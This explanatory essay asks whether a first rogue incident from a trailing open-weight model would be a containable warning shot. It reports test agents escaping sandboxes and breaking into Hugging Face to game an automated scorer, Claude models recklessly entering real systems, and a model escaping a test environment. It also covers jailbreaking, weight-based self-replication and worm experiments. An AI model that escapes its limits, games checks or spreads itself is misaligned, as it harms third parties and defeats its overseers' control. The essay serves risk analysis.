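# Whether a first rogue incident from a trailing open-weight AI model would be a containable warning shot

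## What the question means after the incidents of 2026

Many people expect that the first AI system to go rogue will be a weak one that anybody can download, and that the world will therefore survive and learn from it. Some writers on AI risk find this reassuring because a clumsy system that acts too early would give governments a warning shot, meaning an event of limited harm that changes what decision-makers believe or do about a larger danger of the same kind. Others fear that people might instead get used to rogue agents, or that governments might restrict the wrong thing while nobody watched the strongest systems.

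An AI model like the one behind a chatbot is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which developers adjust during training until the model performs well. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its rival Anthropic keep their best models closed, meaning that they control the weights themselves and let customers send requests. Other developers release open-weight models, whose trained weights are published online so that anyone with the hardware can run and alter them. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time, and today they are usually closed.

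### Why nobody can recall published weights

Downloading a model creates a copy that runs without any connection to the developer. If the developer later regrets the release, it can delete the original file, change the licence and ask hosting sites to take the model down, but these steps don't affect copies people have already downloaded. Users also compress models, retrain them and upload the results under new names, so the developer cannot list every version in circulation. A repaired version replaces the old one only for users who choose to switch.

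In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download, needed to analyse the records of a break-in. The safety filters of the commercial models it tried first blocked the work because the records were full of real attack commands. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines, which kept the sensitive data inside the company. Z.ai would have had no way to stop them. This lack of outside control benefits a company under attack, but it is also the main difficulty in containing a rogue agent that runs on a private machine.

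A trailing open model is an open-weight model less capable than the frontier models of the same date. The capability lag is the time it takes for an open-weight model to match a closed model's capability, at present some months. If F(t) is the capability of the best closed model at date t, and L is the lag, then the capability of the best open model at that date is roughly F(t − L), which rises as F rises. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) predicted that many outside models, including open-source ones, would soon match the capabilities behind OpenAI's own worst accident. OpenAI has an interest in this forecast because it sells closed models, and it gave no figure in months, but the formula supports the forecast as long as the lag stays short. The expectation that a first rogue incident would be containable depends on the model being weak in absolute terms, whereas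 the lag only ensures that it is weaker than the best closed models of the time.

### Rogue, ownerless, containable

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI model to cause harm, as when a thief has a model write break-in code. An AI agent is a model connected to tools such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can act over many steps. In a rogue incident, an agent takes consequential actions that nobody authorised. Rowan Howard-Jones, a researcher quoted in Mint's *Rogue Chinese bots*, describes a case in which someone asks an agent to check a bank balance but forgets to supply the login, and the agent hacks the bank.

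An ownerless incident is a rogue incident in which no operator can switch the agent off. The Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that the United Nations' scientific panel on AI describes loss of control as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. These failures differ greatly in severity, since a company may fail to constrain its agents for a week and still be able to stop them in an afternoon once it finds out. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes what AI systems have already done, which includes breaking into other people's computers and breaking out of test environments, from full escape and infiltration by an AI acting as an insider, which remain hypothetical. An ownerless incident would be close to what he calls full escape. It could also begin as misuse, if somebody told an agent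 to keep itself running no matter what and then lost control of it.

"Containable" has three senses, and people who disagree about warning shots are often using different ones.

- Damage stays bounded: the total harm remains at a level that society can absorb, even if the agent is still running somewhere.
- Spread is halted: the agent reaches no new machines.
- Every running copy is removed.

In practice, an incident can be contained in one of these senses but not another. An agent that lingers on a few thousand neglected devices may do little damage for years, although nobody has managed to remove it. A fast one might cause ruinous losses in a day and be gone the next. The third sense is the hardest to satisfy for a weight-based replicator, an AI agent that spreads by installing its own model weights on other machines and running there. If the model is open-weight, anyone could restart the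 agent from the published files even after every running copy had been removed.

### The incidents of July 2026

The first incidents that the public widely recognised as rogue came from closed frontier models, during their developers' own tests. This contradicts one premise of the expectation of a containable warning shot, which was that the first such incident would come from a trailing open-weight model.

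In early July OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. The test, called ExploitGym, ran in sandboxes, which are meant to keep a model away from outside systems, and OpenAI had reduced the models' usual safeguards. Some tasks had no solution. From 8 July, agents that should have been working alone left each other messages in a shared software store and exploited flaws in that store to reach the internet, where they found exposed passwords for Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production server processes, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. An unreleased research model did most of this, though GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, did some. METR, an outside research group to which OpenAI gave access, counted about 1,200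 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR judged that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did, through its own AI-assisted monitoring. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible, or whether that model was closed or open-weight. On 19 July, an alarm at OpenAI went off over activity inside OpenAI's own network. The next day, OpenAI staff found that Hugging Face had already replaced the passwords the agents had collected. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that the attack had come from its own test.

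SANS Internet Storm Center's early commentary, *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, pointed out that OpenAI had deliberately turned the guardrails down, and advised readers to treat the story as marketing until someone independent corroborated it. METR's investigators have since read through a message archive and some 1,300 transcripts, with considerable help from AI tools that they themselves call unreliable. Hugging Face's records also match OpenAI's, so the event is not in serious doubt. The point about guardrails still holds, and it also matters for open models, which SANS did not discuss. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to remove its safeguards, even if the developer never chose to weaken them as OpenAI did.

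The incident was containable in all three senses. The damage was modest, and the agents' models ran on computers under OpenAI's control, so the company could switch them off. It shut down the workloads of the research model's family and locked away the weights by 23 July, stopped all remaining training and use of the model on 25 July, and found and shut down one more saved version on 29 July. Even with legal and physical control of the model, OpenAI took ten days from the alarm of 19 July to shut it down completely. Detection did not end the attack. METR found that it wound down after many of the agents' runs stopped at once on 12 July, a week before the alarm, and could not establish why they had stopped together. OpenAI also had earlier chances to intervene. On 27 June, for example, its security staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to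 stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported on these missed signals.

Other laboratories had similar trouble. Anthropic has described four incidents in which its Claude models entered real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. Claude had been told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which most Python programmers install their software, and fifteen outside systems ran it. Anthropic at first blamed mainly operational failure, but after more study it concluded that its models had been reckless and had explained away strong evidence that their targets were real. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* reports that in May a Google Gemini model, also in a misconfigured sandbox,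 got into three companies' systems by guessing passwords and using exposed ones. Another fleet of agents, given the task of finding out which entrance to Chengdu Zoo most visitors use, tried to get round a mapping service's bot defences. In October the Chinese company Tencent confirmed that these agents came from its evaluations of other developers' models.

Rogue incidents therefore began before they were recognized in July 2026. One of Anthropic's four incidents dates from January, and the company discovered it in August while assembling records for METR. But the idea took hold in July. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* reported that the head of Anthropic's team for testing dangerous capabilities told his staff to remember the Hugging Face attack as "the first true AI safety incident". Within two days of OpenAI's admission, ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*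 (2026) had "warning shot" in its headline. OpenAI later used the same words.

### The incident that has not come

All of these agents had an operator who could turn them off. News searches up to 4 December 2026 found no report of an incident involving an ownerless agent. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because such an agent has no owner to disclose it. Anthropic found its own cases only by scanning its archived transcripts, first about 141,000 and then 481 million. A model running on a stranger's computer may have no such archive.

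The nearest thing to a public claim came in November, after technical failures at Microsoft, the US aviation regulator, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase. The US homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, passed on a contact's belief that superintelligence might be responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigations pointed to mundane causes, among them a router installation and a software bug. Specialists still speak of self-spreading models in the future tense. "I think they're real. I think we'll see them," Michael Bailey, who studies internet worms at Georgia Tech, said in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*

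An open model could well supply this missing case. To keep running after its operator tries to shut it down, an agent on a closed model would have to get the weights out of a guarded company or find some other way to continue. An agent on an open-weight model can download its own weights from a public website. It would also be more likely to run in conditions like those behind the earlier incidents. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) compares the OpenAI and Anthropic cases with a third set from the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, where an agent invented online identities to press a volunteer into accepting malicious code. It finds the same enabling conditions each time: some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring in real time, and there was a route to the internet. That combination is close to the default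 on a hobbyist's machine, whereas in a laboratory it is a lapse or a deliberate exception for testing.

So the expectation can still be held in a narrower form, which is that the first *ownerless* incident will come from a trailing open model and will do more good than harm. Five things must be true for this to be right.

1. The harm is bounded.
2. People can stop the spread.
3. People recognise the event as an AI agent acting without authorisation, and do not file it under ordinary crime or malfunction.
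4. The response is useful.
5. The lesson carries over to frontier systems.

All five conditions have to hold together. If each had an 80 per cent chance and they were independent, the chance of all five holding would be about one in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The 80 per cent figure is only illustrative, and the conditions are clearly not independent. Some make others less likely, because people have less reason to notice or act when the harm is smaller and the clean-up quicker.

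The fourth condition needs a criterion for useful policy, because almost any alarming event produces some policy. Here, a policy counts as useful if it also lowers the risk from more capable systems. A rule requiring every company to monitor its agents in real time and report unauthorised actions would qualify, if companies obeyed it, because it would apply to the strongest models as well as the one that caused the incident. An order to remove one particular open model from download sites would not qualify, even if it were sensible and prevented a repeat of the incident.

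## How much harm a weaker open model could do

The first of the five conditions is that the harm is bounded. People who expect this usually reason that an agent running on an open model could do only limited harm because the model is weaker than frontier models. Whether that follows depends on the agent's target. To take over a government or a large technology company, a rogue agent would have to overpower defenders with better models, so its success would depend on its relative capability, which is how it compares with the AI its opponents have. The damage it could do to a hospital with unpatched servers and nobody watching the network at night depends on its absolute capability, which is what it can do to a target regardless of what AI anyone else has.

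An agent can be weaker than the best models and still be dangerous. Today's best open model roughly matches the best closed model of some months ago, and a hospital's servers may be no better defended now than they were then.

### How far behind open models are

The research group Epoch AI combines AI models' results on many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones on this index by an average of four months since January 2026, a gap of 8 points. In October 2025 it had put the lag at three months and about 7 points.

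A rogue agent's hacking ability matters more than its general score. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), measures this ability in two ways. The first uses 70 narrow tasks, such as working out what a piece of compiled software does or breaking a cipher. On these, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. The second uses simulated company networks that a model has to break into step by step. There GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore puts the gap between leading open and closed models at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI trusts the network result less because it rests on fewer tests. AISI also thinks it slightly underrated the open models, since it made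 no special effort to get the best out of them.

Other estimates are similar. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same model and found it as capable overall as a closed model from December 2025, and as capable at hacking as one from February 2026. Epoch AI's running list of findings, *Open-weight models*, reported in October that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, was 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier in hacking. Scott Alexander, a blogger who often writes about AI risk, uses a gap of "~6 months" in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026). He says the gap has held for several years and expects it to continue.

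Open-weight models may now fall further behind in hacking ability because some developers are deliberately limiting what they release. Ding and Anderson, reporting on China's AI industry in November 2026, wrote that Tencent and Moonshot AI had reduced the offensive hacking ability of new models before releasing them, and that Alibaba had withheld the weights of its latest flagship. The Chinese government had also proposed an export ban on AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure. These measures don't reduce the hacking ability of GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai published in August.

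### From months to capability

A lag in months can understate how far ahead the frontier is at the moment of comparison. *How far behind is open-source AI* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June 2026, based on a general index of model ability. GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but by then the best closed model scored 60. Epoch's comparison also shows this. It likens the 8-point gap to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

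Researchers often measure an agent's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. If that length doubles every D months and open models trail by L months, the best closed model can handle tasks 2^(L/D) times as long as the best open one can. If D is 4, a 4-month lag means a factor of 2, and a 7-month lag a factor of about 3.4. As a rough estimate, if the best closed model could handle twelve-hour tasks, the best open one could handle tasks of between three and a half and six hours.

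This calculation combines doubling times estimated largely from software tasks with AISI's lag, which comes from success rates on hacking tests, and progress on the two kinds of task need not move together. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of a study that compared models with human hacking experts, allows a cleaner calculation because both numbers are on one scale. Among models released since 2024, the doubling time was 5.7 months. The open model GLM-5 trailed the closed frontier by also 5.7 months, or one doubling, so the factor is 2. The best closed models succeeded half the time on tasks that take an expert a little over three hours, which would put GLM-5 at roughly an hour and a half.

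Trailing by a factor of two or three is a serious handicap against an attentive defender with a better model, but it matters much less when the break-in would take an expert only an hour.

### What Kimi K3 could do

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI, which is part of the US standards agency NIST, tested it together that month (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The main test used "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines on four connected subnetworks. The model starts with a foothold in the network and has to complete a chain of 32 steps to finish the attack, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

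The evaluators also tested Kimi K3 on exploit development, which means turning a known software flaw into a working attack. The test, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. The worst outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The table compares Kimi K3 with the most capable closed US models, whose average ExploitBench score comes from The Decoder.

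| Test | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed US models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average step reached on the simulated network, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on the network, out of 10 attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 (best two models) |
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76.2% |
| Flaws turned into arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 20 (average) |

The table is reassuring about relative capability. Kimi K3 was the strongest open model in these tests, ahead of GLM-5.2, but it was still far behind the closed models. However, the evaluators concluded from its one complete attack that it can autonomously attack small, weakly defended company networks if somebody directs it to and gives it initial access. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The evaluators had arranged for the closed models to run without safeguards, but the public versions of those models have them switched on.

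Most differences between this simulation and a real network would make a real attack harder. The simulation has no human defenders or defensive software, it doesn't penalise a model for setting off an alarm, and its designers deliberately included a route to the goal. With one success in only ten attempts, the true success rate could also plausibly be anything from below 1 per cent to above 40 per cent.

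Even so, a low success rate can still add up to a lot of harm if an agent tries many targets. Expected damage is roughly N × p × h, where N is the number of targets the agent tries, p is its chance of success at each, and h is the average damage per success. Open models' lag mainly lowers p. If there were a thousand networks as weak as the simulated one and the test rates held, the best closed model would break into about 700 and Kimi K3 into about 100. Trying more targets is also cheap. AISI estimated that a full-length run on the simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, although neither got as far as Kimi K3. On real networks, a string of failed break-ins would alert defenders, who could warn one another, so N can't grow without limit.

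The damage per success also varies. An attack on widely used software can reach everyone who runs it, and an open model has already helped to produce one such attack under test conditions. When developers repair a flaw in the Firefox browser, the repair can become public before users get the update, and a skilled reader can use it to find the flaw. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such repairs into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The attacks would need only one click from the victim. This shows that an open model about six months behind the frontier could endanger ordinary users of a major browser. It does not show that GLM-5.3 would do better than Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, because that test targeted Chrome and had a different set-up.

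### What attackers have done with such models

Test results don't show whether these abilities matter in practice, and for a while there was reason to doubt that they did. When GLM-5.2 came out in June, users of Russian-language hacking forums were already discussing how easily they could get around its restrictions with prompts. But Jason Baker, a security consultant quoted in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, said that many of the AI-made attack tools that researchers had found in use weren't very good, and that attackers' skill had not caught up with their ambitions.

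By October some attackers had caught up. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) described a spying operation by a China-linked group the security company calls Vapor Panda. The group used ARTEX, a program that gives a language model hacking tools and splits an intrusion among several agents. ARTEX ran mostly on a DeepSeek model, with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026), one ARTEX controller targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries in 11 days, including foreign ministries, telecom companies and US defence firms.

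It is less clear how many of these attacks succeeded. CrowdStrike's report confirmed that the intruders had been active inside nine organisations. According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), the company also told a trade publication that about 140 of the targets were compromised. That number includes cases in which CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence. The change in speed is clearer. A CrowdStrike executive said that a human hacker at a keyboard typically issues up to 40 commands an hour, and that the company had seen more than 1,500 with ARTEX.

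Most of the techniques were familiar, and some of the victims were poorly secured. At one Greek government body, the operator gave the agent a 2022 copy of the mail server's directory. The agent used authentication keys in it, which the organisation had probably never replaced, to forge an administrator's credentials and read mailboxes. A stronger model would have added little there. The four-year-old keys left this body exposed, though one would expect governments to have an advantage over a trailing model.

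The campaign is evidence about misuse, because a person chose the targets and gave written instructions at decision points. An agent acting alone would lack that help, so the campaign probably overstates what a rogue agent on the same model could achieve today. A Google analyst quoted in iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* saw no evidence yet of fully autonomous hacking. That may be true of criminals and spies, but OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July without anyone telling them to. The group used a DeepSeek model, but it may have bought access from DeepSeek, which can cut off a customer, rather than run downloaded weights.

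An agent also needs a reason to do damage, and a rogue agent may not have the motives of a thief or a spy. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were mostly trying to cheat on a test, and they did modest damage. Vapor Panda's actions are better evidence of what these models make possible than of what an unsupervised agent would choose to do. Open models have also shown some of the rogue agents' behaviour. Ding and Anderson report that Kimi K3 broke out of one of AISI's test environments, though it did not go on to attack other companies' websites.

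### Whether the lag buys time

Alexander makes the best-developed case for not worrying much about rogue open models. He grants that nobody can permanently align an open-weight model (make it reliably do what its makers and users intend), because anybody can retrain it. But if the big companies learn to align their closed models, those models would be about six months ahead of any dangerous open model, and he expects them to use the time to warn people, prepare defences and work out a strategy. He thinks the balance between attack and defence would favour the side with the better AI even after the six months were up.

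This argument concerns the danger of an AI takeover, which depends on relative capability. Alexander doesn't claim that it rules out smaller harms. He expects criminals with open models to do "some number of billions of dollars in damage" before governments step in, though the government response is a separate prediction about politics. So someone could accept his argument and still expect the first ownerless incident to be very expensive.

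Alexander's argument is also conditional. He writes that nobody currently knows how to align AI, and in July the closed models were the ones that broke into other companies. A six-month lead is less useful to a company that cannot rely on its best model, although the company could still use that model under close supervision to look for flaws.

Something like the warning he describes has already happened. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and international warnings to defenders followed. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview out of general release and let selected organisations use it for defensive work. AISI describes the lag as preparation time. The plan depends on what gets done during those months, and it could fail in at least four ways.

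The laboratories have to tell people what they find, but they may hesitate for commercial reasons, or they may not know. Anthropic took about seven months to discover its January 2026 incident. That matches the top of AISI's range for how long open models lag behind, so an open model could have reached the same level of ability before Anthropic noticed anything to report.

People then have to agree that the finding is serious. There is no accepted threshold for when a model is too dangerous to publish, and researchers often disagree about whether bad behaviour in a test would carry over to ordinary use. Even if a laboratory reported everything it saw, the resulting argument could last longer than open models take to catch up.

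Other developers would all have to hold back, since users everywhere can download the same file and a single release would undo the others' restraint. Abdullahi reported in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 to finish safety work. The company also warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems. But it announced the model on 14 August and published the weights before the end of the month, so the delay lasted less than three weeks.

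If developers won't hold back voluntarily, governments need rules ready to use, because few could write, pass and enforce a new law in six months, let alone agree on one with other countries. The White House has a voluntary scheme for reviewing the hacking risk of certain closed frontier models, but according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, it reportedly doesn't cover open ones.

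None of these failures is certain, and defenders can act without waiting for a law. A bank that learns in April what closed models can do may fix its systems by October. But this lead time helps organisations with security staff and money most, and a trailing model is most dangerous to those without them.

### Capability gained after release

Alexander says that today's users can run an open model but cannot improve on it, whereas a decade ago he feared that anyone with the right algorithm could be their own frontier laboratory. He is right about training a new frontier model from scratch, which takes enormous computing power, but users can improve an existing model to some extent once it is public.

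noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai's statement that the model "uses the same base model as GLM-5.2" and owes all its gains to post-training, the further training developers give a model after it has learned from a large body of text. Tests of GLM-5.2 in June would therefore have understated what its base model could be trained to do. Z.ai did this work itself in two months, with expertise and hardware that a hobbyist lacks, but other groups could start from the published GLM-5.2 weights and may achieve similar gains later.

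An old model can also do more if its user lets it work for longer. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* describes a test in which the closed model GPT-5.3 Codex retried the tasks it had failed, this time with a budget of ten million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The length of task it could complete half the time rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, without any change to its weights. That 3.4-fold increase happens to match the handicap from a seven-month lag in the calculation above. Operators already use tokens on this scale. In one ARTEX intrusion, the planning agents alone read about 1.4 billion.

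ARTEX is a third route, since it accepts models from several companies and a better harness makes any model it runs more effective. Its developer withdrew the code in October because of the misuse, but such tools are as hard to recall as model weights, and iTnews reports that copies are still circulating, along with a commercial edition.

Closed models also gain from longer runs and better tools, so the relative gap may stay about the same while the open model's absolute capability rises. A safety test on release day therefore gives a lower bound on what the published weights will eventually be able to do. The first ownerless incident could involve a model that evaluators had cleared a year earlier, running in a harness that didn't exist when they tested it.

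Supporters of open models reply that defenders improve too, using the same tools. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack on its own systems. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that can stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic whom The Next Web also quotes, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

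Each point is right about some defenders. A technology company with its own security team can run an open model over its records the same evening. A hospital may have to keep an old machine running because a scanner depends on it, and AI can't install an update that the manufacturer hasn't written. Defenders also have less and less time to make repairs. Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Linked Threat Actors Weaponize New Vulnerabilities in Under a Day* reports CrowdStrike's view that frontier models are probably adding to the number of flaws that become public, which gives defenders more to repair. Finding more flaws should eventually make software safer, but the slowest organisations are in danger in the meantime. For the next few years, the reply therefore better supports the claim that damage would stay bounded across society than the claim that it would be small.

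### Biological harm

We have assumed so far that harm adds up target by target, which gives people some chance to notice and respond while it is still growing. A contagious disease is different because it can keep spreading after one release without further work by the attacker or the model, so the first disaster from a weak model might not be small.

Alexander thinks a first incident would probably be a containable warning shot. Most bioterrorists have been bad at it, and the median number of deaths in the non-state attacks on the list he consulted is zero. The classic agents, such as anthrax and ricin, don't scale. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. The first AI-assisted attack might therefore kill two people instead of one, and he expects governments would react to that.

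Alexander also gives the strongest objection: attacks are so rare and AI moves so fast that nobody may try one while the boost from AI is between twofold and a thousandfold. If, hypothetically, that boost doubled every four months, it would take about nine doublings, or three years, to cross that range, and those years could easily pass without an attempt. Alexander answers that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, and that hacking alone would get people's attention first. His argument also assumes that the increase is gradual, but an attacker who moved from anthrax, which doesn't normally pass from person to person, to a contagious virus could skip most of the steps between two deaths and a great many.

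It is uncertain how close open models are to giving that kind of help. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that leading models now outperform PhD-level experts on open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, on writing laboratory protocols and on troubleshooting experiments. Open models trail by months, so they should reach similar scores soon if they haven't already. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biological questions than the US models CAISI compared it with. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models' biological ability would soon be great enough to do harm. But growing and releasing a pathogen also takes materials and practical skill.

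For the same reason, biological harm is mainly a misuse problem at present. An agent with no owner would have to hire or deceive people with access to a laboratory, and no recorded rogue incident has come close to that. The first ownerless incident is unlikely to be biological, but if it were, the model's distance behind the frontier would limit the number of deaths less than in any other kind of incident.

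## Whether a spreading open model could be stopped

The second condition is that people can stop the spread. The last section's damage estimate, N × p × h, assumed that one agent's time and budget limit the number of targets, N. That limit no longer holds for an agent that copies itself, because every copy can look for more machines. The agent becomes a large problem if it makes copies faster than people remove them, and otherwise dies out.

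### What an ownerless model needs

To spread without an operator, a model has to find machines that can run it, buy or steal computing power on them, get a copy of its own weights, set them up, and stay there long enough to make the next copy. RepliBench, a set of tests that Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues built at AISI, measures roughly these abilities. An open-weight model can just download its weights. AISI reported that the frontier models it tested did well at obtaining computing power but struggled to set themselves up on it. It added that a model that fails these tasks probably can't replicate, but one that passes them all might still be unable to combine them.

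Those models are now old. Models' success rates on AISI's replication tests rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years, according to *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, Transformer's article on the institute's December 2025 report. AISI still thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, partly because they had trouble getting into new computers and keeping their access. It also had no evidence of a model spontaneously trying to replicate.

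Researchers told the agent to spread in all the experiments described below, so the results measure its ability to spread but not whether it would try without being told. Its inclination may not matter much for an open model, because a person can also start an ownerless incident by telling the model to spread.

### Copying from server to server

In May 2026 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, showed that an AI agent could break into a second server, copy a model there and start it running (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*). Palisade counted a run as a success if the copy answered requests. Excluding runs in which the model refused, Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, succeeded in 16 of 48, and a larger related model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, succeeded in 9 of 47. The closed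 model Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent, although it was copying Qwen's weights because it had no access to its own. Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier, had succeeded in only 6 per cent. If open models follow closed ones on this task with the usual lag, their success rates could also rise quickly.

After a single instruction on a machine in Canada, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself without further help to three more machines, in the United States, Finland and India, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The last copy was ready to continue when the researchers stopped the experiment.

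These were easy targets because each had one planted weakness and no defences, and the researchers told the agent which machine to attack. The target also needed a GPU, the kind of chip that runs AI models, with enough memory to hold the copy, and few servers on the internet have one. Air and colleagues think finding servers that are both suitable and vulnerable would probably be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory.

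*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tested how far an AI agent could spread through a network. A worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another. Older worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so patching the flaws they exploit has been enough to interrupt them. The researchers built a worm that uses an open-weight model to work out a separate attack for each machine, and released it 15 times into an isolated network of 33 simulated machines. After seven days, it had put working copies on an average of 20.4 machines. Only 44 per cent of its individual attempts to take control of a machine succeeded, but other copies kept retrying the machines where earlier attempts had failed. On three machines with flaws published after the model's training, the worm used public information about the flaws to take full control in 41 of 67 attempts.

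No single patch would have stopped this worm. However, every machine had at least one weakness and none ran defensive software, so the result is a poor guide to well-kept networks. The model also ran on a shared bank of GPUs during the main runs. In a separate test, the worm set up its own model on a captured GPU machine in about 69 per cent of 32 attempts.

A weak point of this design is that copies on machines without a GPU have to send their reasoning to a machine with one, and only 5 of the 33 machines had a GPU. Guan and colleagues write that disabling some copies doesn't neutralise the rest, which is true as long as a GPU machine survives. If defenders found and cleaned every GPU machine, the remaining copies couldn't plan anything.

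### Copying between household devices

Anthropic's *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, published on 12 October 2026, considers agents that would run on cheap devices in people's homes. The study tested separate parts of the self-replication process, which Tom's Hardware describes in detail in *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*.

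In one experiment, Qwen3.5-9B, a small model with 9 billion parameters, got an AI model running on eight of nine types of unfamiliar hardware, ranging from small hobbyist boards to data-centre chips. In another, the researchers split a 26-billion-parameter model, Gemma4-26B-A4B, across 15 off-brand Android TV boxes costing about $55 each. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, so a 300-word answer would take about 17 minutes.

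The third experiment tested spread on eight simulated Android devices. An agent using GLM-5.2 completed the sequence on all eight in four of five trials and on seven in the other. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device instead of copying itself. The researchers had deliberately left the devices open. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that this makes the result an upper bound on real-world success. No other open model in the test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it. The smaller models could ask a larger one for help but did not use it well.

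For now, the models that can reliably do the job are too big for these devices. GLM-5.2's hacking ability was a reason for concern in the last section, but GLM-5.2 could not run on a television box, so that concern doesn't carry over directly to the spread discussed here.

Extrapolating from past gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Anthropic projected that models of around 30 billion parameters would close the capability gap by the end of 2026. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that Anthropic expected small weight-based replicators to follow soon afterwards. They would be slow, "with a doubling time of days", according to the study as quoted in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic warns AI could soon self-replicate across everyday smart devices*.

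The projection did not appear to have come true by the start of December. In mid-November, TecnoAndroid's *Worm AI, i test mostrano malware che si adattano come un polpo* still described AI worms as experimental, with none observed in the field, and a search of that month's news found no report of a small model completing Anthropic's sequence. The projection could still prove correct, because the year is not over and researchers may take months to publish such a result.

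In Palisade's work, Qwen3.6-27B, which belongs to the size class in Anthropic's projection, replicated itself in May. It did so on data-centre GPUs, the sort of environment people write AI software for. So on servers, a small model has already done something close to what Anthropic projects for household devices, though the targets were easy in both cases.

Outside experts disagree about how much Anthropic showed. Chris Canal, who runs the model-testing company EquiStamp, told Engadget that he would have started to worry around summer 2027, but that Anthropic may know things about current research that he doesn't. Michael Bailey, the Georgia Tech worm researcher, was not convinced that the study had demonstrated AI adapting malware to new devices, because the break-in was so trivial. He also called "self-replicating" something of a misnomer, because when a model is divided among many devices,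 no device gets a full copy. He expects a real version to install a small program on each device that takes instructions from elsewhere in the network. If he is right, defenders could look for the source of those instructions.

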